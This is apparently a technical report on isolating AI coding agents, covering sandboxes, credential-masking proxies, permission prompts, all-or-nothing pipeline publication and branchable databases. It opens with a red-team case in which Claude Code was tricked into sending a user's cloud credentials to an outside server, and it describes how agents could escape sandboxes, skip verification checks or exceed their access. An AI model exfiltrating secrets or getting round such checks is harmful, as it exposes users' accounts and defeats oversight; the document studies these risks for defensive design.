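In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup work. One step was to read the file containing the user's Amazon cloud credentials and send its contents to an outside server. Claude complied in 24 of 25 attempts. It had little reason to suspect the instruction, which came from its own user. Blocking access to either the file or the outside server would have prevented the theft.

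A credential that never enters the sandbox is safer still. Claude Code can do this by masking. Suppose a command needs a GitHub token:

1. The sandboxed command finds a random placeholder where the token would be.
2. It sends GitHub a request that contains the placeholder.
3. The proxy outside the sandbox checks that GitHub is an approved destination for this token and replaces the placeholder with the real one.
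4. GitHub accepts the request, and the command never sees the token.

A stolen placeholder is useless elsewhere, but the agent can still do whatever the real token permits, such as deleting a repository. The proxy also has to decrypt traffic to swap in the token, so it is part of the trusted base. Anthropic reports that established components such as gVisor have held up across its products, while the proxy it wrote itself was the part that failed in the Cowork case. Teams that write their own proxy should probably test it harder than any other part of the setup.

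Codex's cloud version runs tasks in two phases, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. The setup phase has network access and secrets so that it can install packages. The platform then removes the secrets, and the agent works offline by default.

### Coding agents on a laptop

A developer's laptop is harder to protect than the taxi pipeline, because the agent works among personal files and needs many different tools. The table compares the limits on a pipeline step with the defaults of two widely used coding agents. The Claude Code column shows the defaults after the user turns the sandbox on.

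| | Taxi pipeline step | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sandbox on by default** | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Can read** | Its input tables | Almost any file | Almost any file, including credentials |
| **Can write** | One returned table | Project and temporary folders | Project and temporary folders |
| **Network** | None | None unless the user allows it | Only domains the user has allowed |

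Both laptop agents allow reading almost everywhere, so they rely heavily on their network limits. Carelessly approving one domain can expose far more than the project folder.

Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start. Its built-in file tools follow separate permission rules, while hooks and local tool servers run with the user's full access. If the sandbox cannot start, perhaps because a package is missing, Claude Code by default runs the commands without it. The agent can also ask to repeat a failed command outside the sandbox. These settings turn the sandbox on and remove both fallbacks:

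```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false
  }
}
```

They don't sandbox the other tools. Anthropic recommends sandboxing those by running the whole Claude Code process in a container, a virtual machine or its separate sandbox program.

### Why frequent permission prompts stop working

When Anthropic launched Claude Code, the agent asked for permission before every write, shell command and network connection. Users approved about 93% of the requests. Most requests were probably harmless, so the approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. But when careful reading rarely turns up a problem, people get used to clicking "yes", even when a command is dangerous. Anthropic saw this approval fatigue within weeks.

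A sandbox makes many permission prompts unnecessary. If a command can write only to the project folder and cannot reach the internet, the agent can run it without asking. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing reduced prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. The remaining prompts would mostly concern actions outside the sandbox's limits, but the figure doesn't show that people judge those prompts any better.

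Another way to reduce permission prompts is to use a model to approve or block actions. Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier that blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of actions that go beyond what the user wanted. The classifier may be useful inside a sandbox, but it misses too many of these actions to replace the sandbox.

### How many people use a sandbox

*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) surveyed 68 users of AI coding agents. Only 26 (38.2%) were using a sandbox, while 7 had stopped using one and 35 had never tried. Among the non-users, 60% said they had never considered it, and about a quarter thought the benefit did not justify the effort. The 33 people who had used a sandbox complained most often about networking and having to set up their tools again (8 mentions each). Seven found it hard or slow to share files with the sandbox.

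Prasakis informally surveyed people reached through a professional network, a startup community and a university course. A third of them worked in security, so the general rate of sandbox use could well be lower. But some Codex users may have had a sandbox without knowing it, since Codex turns one on by default. If most people who don't use a sandbox have never thought about whether to use one, defaults probably matter more than advice.

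Prasakis built SideKernel, a microVM for Macs, to remove the obstacles. It starts with one command, opens the current folder inside the virtual machine, carries over the user's Claude Code configuration and keeps login credentials outside. It passed 19 of 23 tests of convenience features, as many as Docker's commercial product, but Prasakis designed the tests. Some of the convenience reduces safety. The agent can change or delete anything in the shared folder, and the user can cut off the network but cannot yet limit it to chosen sites.

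### Choosing a boundary

Little research directly compares sandboxes with other defences. Rashidi's survey, from July 2026, covers 39 papers on the security of agents' execution environments. None of the five papers on isolation or the six on access control tests its mechanism against the other kind on a shared benchmark. These papers therefore don't show whether a sandbox or a set of permission rules stops more of the same attacks, or how much using both adds. Rashidi also notes that the papers assume whoever writes the rules is competent and honest, although a mistake in an allowlist can make a strong sandbox ineffective.

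The choice of sandbox has to depend on what each mechanism enforces and what could break it. Wang and Zheng measured the start-up times in the table for process sandboxes and Docker, and gave an approximate figure for gVisor.

| Boundary | Must be correct | Start-up | Compatibility | Reasonable use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Process sandbox** | The computer's kernel and the sandbox's rules | About 6 ms | Good, but some tools need exceptions | A supervised agent on a laptop |
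| **Container** | The computer's kernel and the container software | About 260 ms | Good | Packaging tools, or a second layer inside a virtual machine |
| **gVisor** | gVisor and the parts of the kernel it uses | About 200 ms | Some tools run slowly or fail | Many short jobs on servers |
| **WebAssembly** | The language runtime | Short, with no system to boot | Needs specially compiled programs | Small functions with few libraries |
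| **MicroVM** | The monitor, host system and processor | 100 ms to a few hundred, or less from a saved copy | Good, but files and networking need setup | Unattended agents and untrusted code |

For an agent that repairs the taxi pipeline unattended, a microVM seems worth the few hundred milliseconds it adds, since a run takes minutes. The agent's loop should be able to reach only the model and the Bauplan service, and a proxy outside the sandbox should hold the keys for both. These limits would also keep a confused agent from acting on real websites, as some agents have done during testing.

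### What a sandbox cannot decide

Even a microVM without network access or credentials would not stop the agent that doubles every fare, because its code reads only A and returns only B. Abdollahi and colleagues explicitly exclude the correctness of an agent's output from Airlock's guarantees.

The sandbox also stops protecting against a change once the change leaves it. If an engineer accepts the new step, the code will run on real trips every night and the dashboard will show its totals. OpenAI advises users to test Codex's changes and review the differences, as they would for any other proposed code. In the taxi pipeline, the agent's tables can stay on a branch until the verifier accepts or rejects them.

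## Publish a data pipeline's results all at once or not at all

Readers get a new A with an old B if they read between the taxi pipeline's two writes, or if the run crashes there. The platform can prevent this by writing the new tables where production readers do not look, then making them all visible in a single step. Iceberg does this for one table, and Bauplan extends it to a whole pipeline.

### How a single table changes

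*Towards Unified File Management for Data Lakehouse Systems* (Oh, Kimball and colleagues, 2026) describes the data files and several layers of metadata that make up an Iceberg table. A manifest lists data files and statistics about them, such as the smallest and largest value in each column. A manifest list names the manifests that make up one snapshot. A root metadata file points to the manifest list, and the catalog holds a pointer to the root file.

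A program that replaces A works from the bottom up:

1. It writes the new data files.
2. It writes a new manifest, a new manifest list and a new root file.
3. It asks the catalog to change A's pointer from the old root file to the new one.

The last operation is a *compare-and-swap*. The catalog changes the pointer only if it still points to the root file the program started from. If another program has changed the pointer in the meantime, the swap fails and the first program has to try again from the newer version.

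Readers follow the pointer, so they get the old table until the swap and the new one afterwards. A crash before the swap leaves files that no reader can find. Delta Lake, another table format, arranges its metadata differently but relies on the same order. According to *Characterizing and Fixing Silent Data Loss in Spark-on-AWS-Lambda with Open Table Formats* (2026), a program first writes the data files and then adds an entry to the table's log, and readers cannot see the new rows until that entry exists.

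Each table has its own pointer, so replacing A and B takes two swaps, and a crash can happen between them. Oh and colleagues say this is why the table formats alone do not support transactions across several tables.

### Commits, branches and merges

Bauplan's catalog is a PostgreSQL database. Each time a table changes, Sheng and colleagues use a single database transaction to update the table's pointer and record a commit of the whole lakehouse.

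A branch is a named pointer to a commit, so creating one only adds a pointer to the catalog. Writing a table on the branch creates a new commit and moves that branch's pointer to it, but doesn't move production's pointer. When a program appends rows to a table on a branch, the platform stores new files only for those rows and keeps sharing the existing files.

A merge finds the table changes that one branch has and the other lacks, and applies them to the other branch as one new commit. The commits from a successful Monday run would look like this (each one also lists the two source tables):

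| Commit | Table A | Table B | What points to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sunday's | Sunday's | Production, until the merge |
| 2 | Monday's | Sunday's | The run's branch, after step 1 |
| 3 | Monday's | Monday's | The run's branch, after step 2 |
| 4 | Monday's | Monday's | Production, after the merge |

Production never points to commit 2, the only one in which the tables do not match.

The idea is older than Bauplan. *The Data Lakehouse* (Mazumdar, Hughes and Onofre, 2023) names two tools, Project Nessie and lakeFS, that isolate changes to several tables on a branch and merge them atomically. Bauplan's versioning began as an extension of Nessie, according to Dremio's *Bauplan Reloaded* (2025). But someone has to remember to use the branches, and an agent that runs the pipeline directly on production can still leave production half-updated.

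### The four steps of a run

Bauplan therefore builds the branch into the operation that starts a pipeline. Sheng and colleagues give the protocol in four steps:

1. The platform opens a temporary branch from the target branch.
2. It runs the pipeline and writes each table to the temporary branch.
3. It runs the data tests and any verifier on that branch.
4. If no step or test has failed, it merges the temporary branch into the target and deletes it.

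After a failure, the platform leaves the target unchanged and keeps the temporary branch so that an engineer or an agent can query the faulty tables.

The target does not have to be production. In this example, adapted from Sheng and colleagues, an agent's work goes to a branch of its own first:

```python
before = client.get_commits(ref="main", limit=1)[0]
work = client.create_branch("taxi_fix", from_ref="main")
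result = client.run("taxi_pipeline/", ref=work)

if result.success() and verification_passed():
    client.merge(work, into="main")
```

Production is `main`, and the agent works on `taxi_fix`. The `run` call opens a temporary branch from `taxi_fix` and merges it back, so even the agent's own branch never holds a half-finished result. The final merge publishes the work. An agent with permission to make that call could skip the check before it, so the last two lines belong in a program the agent does not control.

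### Two runs of the taxi pipeline

The table shows a successful run on Monday and a failed one on Tuesday, both targeting production. The clock times are invented. Bold marks the moments when readers get tables that do not match.

| Time | Event | Readers see, without the protocol | Readers see, with the protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mon 02:00 | Run starts | Sunday's A and B | Sunday's A and B |
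| Mon 02:04 | Step 1 writes A | **Monday's A, Sunday's B** | Sunday's A and B |
| Mon 02:07 | Step 2 writes B | Monday's A and B | Sunday's A and B |
| Mon 02:08 | Tests pass, platform merges | Monday's A and B | Monday's A and B |
| Tue 02:00 | Run starts | Monday's A and B | Monday's A and B |
| Tue 02:04 | Step 1 writes A | **Tuesday's A, Monday's B** | Monday's A and B |
| Tue 02:05 | Step 2 crashes | **Tuesday's A, Monday's B** | Monday's A and B |
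| Tue 08:00 | Dashboard joins A to B | **Tuesday's A, Monday's B** | Monday's A and B |

Without the protocol, even the successful run exposes mismatched tables for three minutes. The protocol makes readers wait slightly longer for new data, and on Tuesday morning they get Monday's figures. It guarantees that A and B match, but not that they are up to date. Someone still has to notice the failed run, and displaying the data's date on the dashboard would help.

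Retrying a half-finished run can also duplicate data. Palantir's *Transactions*, part of the Foundry platform's documentation, describes a job that appends new orders to one table and then fails before it writes to a second. With ordinary Iceberg, those orders stay in the first table, and the retry reads and appends them again. If the platform discards everything from the failed attempt, a retry is safe.

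The evidence that agents can fail safely under this arrangement is limited but encouraging. In Tagliabue and Greco's repair prototype, some models, including GPT-5-mini, failed to fix the pipeline, but the lakehouse showed no disruption. They tested one simulated fault and did not report a systematic count.

### Assumptions behind the guarantee

"All or nothing" applies only to the tables that one run produces. If an agent deletes step 2 from the project, or runs a copy that contains only step 1, the run succeeds and the platform publishes a new A with an old B without violating the protocol. To guarantee that no reader gets that combination, the platform also needs a check that rejects any merge that changes A but not B.

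All writes must also go through the protocol. Palantir makes a similar guarantee for Iceberg tables in Foundry, but only for jobs that run through Foundry's build system. An outside program that writes to the same catalog gets Iceberg's ordinary behaviour. An agent with the credentials for such a program can therefore bypass the guarantee by accident.

Finally, readers have to read all the tables from the same commit. A single query that joins A to B can do this easily. But a dashboard that sends one query for A just before the merge and another for B just after it will combine Sunday's A with Monday's B. On Bauplan, a query can specify the commit to read from, so the dashboard can look up the current commit once and use it for both queries.

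### Reverting a table

Because old commits stay in the catalog, the platform can return a table to an earlier snapshot, even if an agent has deleted the table. If the run above published bad totals in B, this call would restore the earlier version:

```python
client.revert_table(table="B", source_ref=before.hash, into_branch="main")
```

The call changes only B, so if the run also changed A, production now has a new A with an old B, which is the state the protocol prevents. It is safer to open a branch, revert both tables there, run the usual checks and merge it.

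A revert also needs the old data files, but storage costs will keep growing unless someone eventually deletes old files. Oh et al. warn that current lakehouse systems can delete files that are still in use, because they do not track every path by which a reader can reach a file. For example, a cleanup job that checked only production's current tables could delete files that a revert or an open branch needs. Their catalog, Raven, records all these references in one database and deletes a file only when nothing refers to it. A team that relies on reverts should find out how long its platform keeps old snapshots and whether the cleanup accounts for every branch. An agent should not be able to start the cleanup or shorten the retention period.

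### Multi-version concurrency control

Databases such as PostgreSQL solved a similar problem with *multi-version concurrency control*, or MVCC. The database keeps several versions of a row. A transaction reads the versions that were current when it started, and other transactions can't see the new versions it writes until it commits. A program that adds up all the balances during Alice's payment to Bob therefore uses both old balances, and the payment doesn't have to wait for the program to finish.

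Tagliabue and colleagues take MVCC as the model for their lakehouse. The parts correspond closely, with one exception in the last row:

| MVCC in a database | Bauplan |
|---|---|
| Versions of a row | Snapshots of a table |
| The fixed view that a transaction reads | The commit from which a run starts |
| New versions that others cannot see yet | Tables on the temporary branch |
| Settlement | Merge |
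| A failed transaction's versions stay invisible | A failed run's branch stays open to others |

A lakehouse cannot use the database's code as is, because it separates storage from computing. PostgreSQL handles every read and write itself, so after a crash it can identify the versions an unfinished transaction left behind and ignore them. A lakehouse's storage service only receives files and has no record that the files for A and the files for B belong together.

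Bauplan's `run` operation starts every step and sends all the resulting tables to the same temporary branch. This works only because the steps return their tables to the platform. A step that wrote its own files to storage, as in the Airflow example from the discussion of declarative interfaces, would bypass the branch.

The alternative is to let programmers write the transaction logic themselves. Prefect, a tool for scheduling pipelines, lets them group steps into a transaction and attach code that undoes each step if a later one fails. But Sheng and colleagues point out that Prefect does not control the data, so the programmer has to get every undo operation right. With agents, the same model whose errors the undo code is supposed to repair might well write that code.

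Bauplan's version of MVCC is coarser than a database's because it versions whole tables, and each run needs extra catalog operations. It suits jobs that run for minutes and rewrite entire tables, but not applications that change single rows many times a second. Row-based databases have their own branches for those applications.

It is also less exact about concurrent work. Databases specify which overlaps between transactions they allow, but Sheng and colleagues leave that analysis for later. Suppose someone corrects the trips table in production during the nightly run. The run started from the earlier commit, so A and B agree with each other but both use the uncorrected trips. The merge would probably not report a conflict, because the run never changed trips.

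### How a failed run can still reach production

Sheng and colleagues used Alloy to test whether a branch behaves like a transaction. Alloy searches small cases for a sequence of operations that breaks a stated property. Their model contains tables, snapshots, commits and branches. The only operation that changes data creates a table on a branch, records a new commit and moves the branch's pointer. A run applies this operation to each table in a list in turn, and either finishes or fails partway.

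The model reproduced the mismatch that occurs without temporary branches. It also turned up a sequence in which the protocol is in use and production still ends up half-finished. In terms of the taxi pipeline, with a table C added as the second agent's own work:

| Event | Production | Second agent's branch |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday's run writes A to its temporary branch and crashes | Monday's A and B | Does not exist yet |
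| A second agent opens a branch from the leftover branch | Monday's A and B | Tuesday's A, Monday's B |
| The second agent adds table C and finishes without errors | Monday's A and B | Tuesday's A, Monday's B, new C |
| Someone merges the second agent's branch | **Tuesday's A, Monday's B, new C** | Tuesday's A, Monday's B, new C |

The second agent never touched A, but a merge applies every change that the source branch has and production lacks, including changes the branch inherited. A reviewer who had asked for table C might look only at C and approve the merge.

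This failure doesn't require an attacker. An agent has a good reason to start from the leftover branch, because doing so avoids repeating step 1, and Sheng and colleagues describe this shortcut as a way to save computation. The result is correct if the agent repairs step 2 and produces Tuesday's B before merging. The danger is that it merges without doing so.

The counterexample concerns the design, and Sheng and colleagues do not report that it has happened to a customer. The search also cannot rule out other faults, because Alloy checks only cases up to a chosen size.

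### Closing the gap

PostgreSQL avoids this problem because nobody can see a failed transaction's data or build on it. Bauplan could hide failed branches in the same way, but engineers would then lose the half-finished tables that help them find the fault. There are several other options, each of which forbids something useful:

| Rule | What it forbids |
|---|---|
| No one may open a branch from another branch | Running a pipeline on an agent's own branch, which needs a temporary branch |
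| Hide failed branches completely | Inspecting the failed tables and reusing A |
| Allow queries on failed branches, but no new branches or merges from them | Reusing A |
| Let only the platform resume a failed run | Improvised repairs that start from the failed branch |
| Block merges from such a branch until a run has produced the missing tables | Publishing unrelated work, such as C, before B is ready |

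Sheng and colleagues discuss hiding failed branches and suggest that the platform could sometimes resume a run by itself. They are reluctant to ban creating branches from other branches. Their general point is that temporary branches need more limited visibility, and the rule that allows only queries is a stricter version of it. The rule that blocks merges is another possibility, but the platform would have to track which tables are missing.

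Allowing only queries seems the best default. It keeps the evidence that an engineer needs, although step 1 must then be repeated, which takes four minutes for the taxi pipeline. A repair agent can start from the commit at which the failed run began, which contains the same source data and a matching A and B. Bauplan records that commit and a copy of the code for every run. These records also make faults easier to reproduce, since a pipeline that failed yesterday may succeed today just because its input has changed.

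If step 1 takes hours, it makes sense for the platform to resume the run. But it would have to confirm that neither step 1's code nor its source data had changed, because otherwise the new B might not match the old A.

Sheng and colleagues published the counterexample in January 2026, and *GitLake*, their paper from July, still leaves the choice of a fix to future work. In the meantime, the check that rejects a merge with a new A and an old B would also catch this case, if someone has written it for every group of tables that belong together.

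### The vendor's measurements

Bauplan and its academic co-authors supplied all of the performance figures for GitLake, the company's versioning layer. In production, opening a branch takes about 80 milliseconds at the 95th percentile. Sheng and colleagues also report about ten merge conflicts per 100,000 attempts. They attribute the low rate to tables being generated by code, so a conflict arises only when people or agents change the same code at the same time. The figure counts conflicts that the platform detected, but changes to different tables can also be incompatible.

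In the company's benchmarks, the closest equivalents to a branch in Snowflake and Databricks, its two largest competitors, were 100 times slower. At 100 times 80 milliseconds, each operation would take 8 seconds, which would hardly matter for one nightly run but could slow down an agent that tries dozens of repairs. GitLake was also up to 25 times faster than Nessie at common catalog operations. Bauplan has published the benchmark code, so others can check the comparison.

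The company's counts of its own use are harder to reconcile. The January paper mentions millions of branches in total, while *GitLake* gives hundreds of thousands in one passage and hundreds of thousands per week in another. The scale is clearly large, but precise calculations from these numbers would be unreliable.

The papers do not report the more important figures, which are how many failed runs the protocol has kept out of production and how much time it adds to a run. Research on other designs suggests that the added time can be small. *LakeVilla* (Götz, Ritter and Giceva, 2025) added transactions across several tables to Iceberg and Delta Lake and measured a slowdown of about 2% for writes and 2.5% for reads on standard benchmarks.

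The DuckLake system instead moves all the metadata into a database. The database can then change many tables in one transaction, but it must also hold statistics for every column of every file. Oh and colleagues measured about 109 gigabytes of metadata for one table with 10,000 columns and 100,000 files. With ten columns, the same number of files needed only 0.15 gigabytes, so this is mainly a problem for very wide tables.

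### Whether Snowflake and Databricks lack this

In January 2026, Sheng and colleagues wrote that neither Snowflake nor Databricks offered a ready-made interface for pipeline transactions. By July they had narrowed the claim to pipelines written in several languages, and that version is largely right. The original claim is no longer true of Databricks, and it was too strong for Snowflake pipelines that only change rows in existing tables.

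Databricks now supports transactions across tables, and Databricks' *Transactions* gives the rules. If both steps of the taxi pipeline were in SQL, this block would publish A and B together:

```sql
BEGIN ATOMIC
  DELETE FROM a;
  INSERT INTO a SELECT ... FROM taxi_trips JOIN taxi_zones ...;
  DELETE FROM b;
  INSERT INTO b SELECT ... FROM a GROUP BY ...;
END;
```

If any statement fails, Databricks undoes them all. The block can also include the checking step, as a test that raises an error if, for example, B is empty. The catalog feature that these transactions require became generally available in May 2026, according to Microsoft (2026), which offers Databricks on its Azure cloud. Mathew, Jain and colleagues explain in *Transactions on the Open Lakehouse Unlock Mission-Critical Warehousing Workloads* that before then, teams often built their own transaction frameworks or exposed new tables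 only once all were ready, while some accepted the inconsistencies.

Several limits on these transactions matter for agents. A transaction cannot create, alter or drop a table, so A and B have to exist already. It can involve at most 100 tables and last at most 48 hours, and it can write only to tables that Databricks' own catalog manages. Databricks' *Transaction modes* specifies that the statements must be SQL, although a Python or Scala program can send them. A Python program can also keep a transaction open while it does its own calculations, then insert the results. But Databricks rolls the transaction back after ten idle minutes, and everything has to go through one session, so separate Python functions on separate machines, as in the taxi pipeline, cannot share a transaction.

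Snowflake also supports transactions, but any statement that creates or alters a table immediately commits the open transaction, according to Snowflake's *Transactions*. This includes `CREATE TABLE ... AS SELECT`, a common way to write a pipeline's output. If an agent put two such statements between `BEGIN` and `ROLLBACK`, each would take effect immediately and the rollback would undo neither. Snowflake's *Transactions and Apache Iceberg™ tables* confirms that the same rule splits transactions on Iceberg tables. Deleting and inserting rows in existing tables avoids the problem.

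If one statement in a Snowflake transaction fails, the others can still take effect unless the user has turned on a setting that cancels the whole transaction. A script that ignores the error and continues to the end would publish a new A without a new B.

Neither system fully protects a reader that queries A and B separately. In Snowflake, each query sees the data committed before that query began, even within one transaction. Databricks fixes a transaction's view of each table when the transaction first reads that table, so a transaction that first reads A before an update and B after it could apparently still get mismatched versions. Foundry avoids this for its own jobs by capturing all of a job's input tables when the job starts.

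| Platform | What takes effect together | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| **Bauplan** | All tables from one run, in SQL or Python | Leftover branches can carry partial results into production |
| **Databricks** | SQL statements in one transaction | Cannot create or alter tables |
| **Snowflake** | Statements that change rows in one transaction | Creating or altering a table ends the transaction early |
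| **Foundry** | All Iceberg writes in one job | Jobs that write to the same table have to queue |

Foundry's queue prevents most conflicts between pipeline jobs, but routine maintenance can still change a table during a job. The job then fails at the end, and Palantir's build system reruns the whole job.

A team whose pipeline is entirely in SQL can therefore get all-or-nothing publication on Databricks, or on Snowflake with more care, without moving its data to a new platform. The agent should submit only the transformations, and a fixed program should wrap them in the transaction. If the agent writes the transaction itself, one misplaced `CREATE TABLE` in Snowflake can break the guarantee.

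## Give agents branches of a live database

The taxi pipeline rewrites whole tables once a night. An online shop's database is harder to protect from an agent, because customers place orders and pay while the agent works, and each purchase changes only a few rows. Developers also change the tables' structure with migrations, scripts that make changes such as adding a column and filling it in.

Ang, Durand and colleagues (2026), in *BranchBench*, give an example in which an agent assigns a loyalty tier to every customer:

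1. The agent opens branch B1 from production and adds a `tier` column.
2. It opens B2 from B1 and fills in the tiers from past payments. Test queries show nearly everyone in the lowest tier.
3. It opens B3 from B1 and tries different thresholds. The tests pass.
4. It merges B3 into production and deletes the other branches.

Nothing the agent writes on a branch is guaranteed to stay out of production unless the branching system is correct and the agent has no write access to production. With both in place, the agent's writes can't change production before the merge. DoltHub (2026), which makes the branchable database Dolt, points out that Dolt enforces permissions for each branch inside the database. Competing systems manage branches through a separate interface. An agent with the key to that interface may be able to overwrite production, so a fixed program should hold the key.

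### Why savepoints are not enough

A savepoint marks a position inside a transaction so that a program can undo everything after it and keep the work before it. In principle, the agent could start a transaction, add the column, set a savepoint, fill in the tiers and roll back if the thresholds are bad.

But databases are designed for short transactions. While one stays open, the database has to keep old row versions that it could otherwise delete. In PostgreSQL, adding a column also locks the table until the transaction ends. If the agent spends twenty minutes on the thresholds, every query on the customer table has to wait. If the agent's connection drops, it loses all its work.

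Savepoints also allow only one alternative at a time. The agent has to undo B2's tiers before building B3's, so it cannot query the two side by side or let a second agent work on one of them.

They work well when an agent tries alternatives one after another and discards each, as long as it works on a copy that no customer uses. That copy can be hard to make. PostgreSQL 18 can clone a database quickly on some file systems, but only while nobody is connected to the original, so this doesn't work for a live shop's database.

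### Three places to build in copy-on-write

Copy-on-write lets a branch share data with its parent until one of them changes it. Designers can build this into the storage under the database, the recovery log or the structure that holds the tables.

Xata and TigerData create branches in the storage layer. It divides the disk into blocks, typically of 4 to 64 kilobytes, and gives each branch an index that initially points to the parent's blocks. The database software reads through this index, so it doesn't have to handle branches itself. But each branch needs a newly started database server, and changing one small row can force the storage layer to copy a whole block. The storage layer also has no record of which rows a block contains, so it cannot merge two branches row by row.

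Neon creates branches using PostgreSQL's recovery log, where PostgreSQL records each change before updating the data files so that it can recover from a crash. Each log entry has a number. Neon treats the log as the primary record, so a new branch is just a pointer to a position in it (Soto, 2026, *WAL + S3*). Suppose an agent opens a branch at entry 5,000. To read a page (the 8-kilobyte unit in which PostgreSQL stores rows), Neon finds the latest copy saved at or before entry 5,000 and applies any later changes up to that entry. It then applies the branch's own changes.

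Each Neon branch runs its own PostgreSQL server. Neon deliberately offers no automatic merge, because PostgreSQL has no built-in way to reconcile two different changes to the same row.

Dolt stores a table as a tree with the rows in its leaves. It identifies each node by a hash, a fingerprint computed from the node's contents, and each node lists the hashes of the nodes below it. A branch is a pointer to the top of a tree. When the agent changes a row, Dolt writes a new leaf and new versions of the nodes above it, and shares everything else with the parent branch. A read starts at the top and follows the tree down to the row.

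If two parts of a tree have the same hash, they have the same contents, so Dolt can compare branches by examining only the parts that differ. To merge two branches, it compares each with their common ancestor and combines the changes, unless they conflict.

The designs also affect live users differently. A heavy query on a Neon branch runs on that branch's own server. Dolt's branches share one server process, so an agent's query could slow the shop down if production runs there too. Cloning the Dolt database to another server would avoid this.

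### What BranchBench found

BranchBench tests how well databases support agents that explore many alternatives. In each step, a program opens a branch, changes data or table structures, runs queries to evaluate the result and sometimes deletes the branch. The agents are simulated, so the results do not depend on any language model.

In March 2026, Ang and colleagues tested Neon, Xata, TigerData and Doltgres, the version of Dolt that accepts PostgreSQL's SQL. They also tested PostgreSQL's transactions and its cloning feature. Each workload had a two-hour limit. The table gives the steps that the two strongest systems completed:

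| Workload | What the simulated agents do | Steps | Neon | Dolt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Software development** | Change tables, fill in data and run tests | 100 | 25 | 100 |
| **Failure search** | Replay past changes to find a fault | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Data cleaning** | Try different repairs for bad values | 200 | 26 | 200 |
| **Tree search** | Extend the most promising of many plans | 1,000 | 33 | 170 |
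| **Simulation** | Run independent random trials | 1,000 | 348 | Unknown |

No system completed all five. Neon's hosted service allowed only 20 live branches at once, and most of its failures came from that limit. Dolt ran out of time because its queries were slow.

Neon took up to 25 times as long as Dolt to create a branch and up to 1,500 times as long to switch to one. But Dolt's range reads and joins were 5 to 4,000 times slower than Neon's. Dolt was faster at looking up single rows, partly because requests to Neon crossed a network. Ang, Weldon and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in a shorter paper, *BranchBench: An Extensible Benchmark for Agentic Database Branching*, that comparing hosted Neon with Dolt on their own server was not a controlled test.

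The benchmark also had no live users, and all its branches belonged to one task, so it provides no evidence about how much an agent's branches slow down production.

### Dolt's slow reads

Ang and colleagues attribute Dolt's slow reads to its tree, which grows as branches and changes accumulate. But in one of their tests, adding branches did not slow reads on a single branch.

DoltHub's *BranchBench Performance Update* (2026) identifies another cause. To find a range of about 100 orders, Doltgres scanned all 150,000 rows instead of using the table's index. After a fix, the median time fell from 1,032 milliseconds to 1.58, compared with 1.50 for ordinary PostgreSQL. DoltHub also cut the time for a query from the simulation workload from 44 seconds to 4, mainly by changing how the database joins two tables, but PostgreSQL took 0.2 seconds.

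Much of the measured slowdown therefore came from faulty query planning and was not inherent to the tree. DoltHub has an interest in that conclusion, but it published the query plans from before and after the changes. It reported on only two queries and did not rerun the five workloads. The shared server remains a limit, since Dolt's total read speed in BranchBench stopped rising at four simultaneous branches.

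### Finding one bad transaction among 1,000

Suppose each order in the shop's database records how many items it contains, and a test finds an order whose count is wrong. The agent has a copy of the database from before the error and a log of the 1,000 transactions since then. It opens a branch from the old copy, replays the first 500 transactions and checks the count. Each result halves the range that can contain the fault. In Ang and colleagues' example the culprit is transaction 372, which gives this search:

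| Branch | Replay up to | Count correct? | Fault must be in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | No | 1–500 |
| 2 | 250 | Yes | 251–500 |
| 3 | 375 | No | 251–375 |
| 4 | 312 | Yes | 313–375 |
| 5 | 343 | Yes | 344–375 |
| 6 | 359 | Yes | 360–375 |
| 7 | 367 | Yes | 368–375 |
| 8 | 371 | Yes | 372–375 |
| 9 | 373 | No | 372–373 |
| 10 | 372 | No | 372 |

Ten branches are enough because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The search assumes the count stays wrong once a transaction breaks it. If a later transaction temporarily corrects the count, the search can miss the original fault.

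The agent replays 3,622 transactions in total if every branch starts from the old copy, but only 999 if each branch starts from the latest state that passed the check. The second approach needs only a single sequence of passing states, which savepoints can provide.

On Neon, the agent could skip the replay and open each branch at the right position in the log, as long as Neon still has that part. Neon keeps one day of history by default, according to its *Branching* page, last updated in July 2025. A team that discovers errors after a week would need to keep a longer history.

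The speed of opening a branch hardly matters in the failure search. Suppose it takes 5 seconds on one system and 0.2 seconds on another. Opening ten branches then takes 50 seconds or 2 seconds, which is little if each replay and check takes a minute. A tree search that opens 1,000 branches one at a time would spend 83 minutes opening them on the slower system and about 3 minutes on the faster one. Consistent with this, every system in BranchBench completed the failure search except Xata, whose staff had disabled the researchers' access. The benchmark's version of the search was fairly light, with about 50 changes per branch.

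It is uncertain how many teams need thousands of branches. Ang and colleagues cite an experiment in which tree search raised an agent's success rate on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, from 3.4% to 30.6%. Stronger models start from a much higher rate and may gain less. DAPLab's *Branchable Databases Aren't Ready for Agentic Workloads* (2026), from the Columbia University group behind the benchmark, notes that many agents still work sequentially, much like a person who opens one branch to test a migration. For such agents, permissions, merging and the protection of personal data seem to matter more than branching speed.

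### Personal data in branches

A branch of the shop's database gives the agent every customer's name, address and order history. On Neon, it can also include user accounts and login sessions, according to Neon's *Branch your backend*. Branching doesn't stop the agent from reading this data or sending it elsewhere.

Neon advises against directly branching a production database that contains personal data. Its anonymised branches, a beta feature, replace sensitive values with realistic fake ones. A fixed program should create these branches so that the agent can never access the unmasked data. Masking can hide the fault the agent is looking for, such as a crash caused by an unusual character in a name. If the agent only needs to test a change to table structures, a branch without rows may be enough.

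Permissions can also become outdated. Databricks, whose Lakebase database uses the same design as Neon, says that revoking a role's access on one branch doesn't affect the others, so someone who loses access to production may still be able to read the same data on an old branch. Deleting branches promptly limits this risk. Neon's web console sets new branches to be deleted after a day by default, but a program that creates branches for agents should set an expiry date for each one.

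### Moving the changes into production

If the agent opens its branch at 10:00 and finishes the loyalty tiers at 14:00, the branch is missing four hours of the shop's orders. Neon can reset a branch to production's current state, but the agent then has to redo its changes. *Zeta-Lite* (2026), a paper on a small database that runs in a web browser, describes a way to move a branch's starting point forward while keeping the work done on it.

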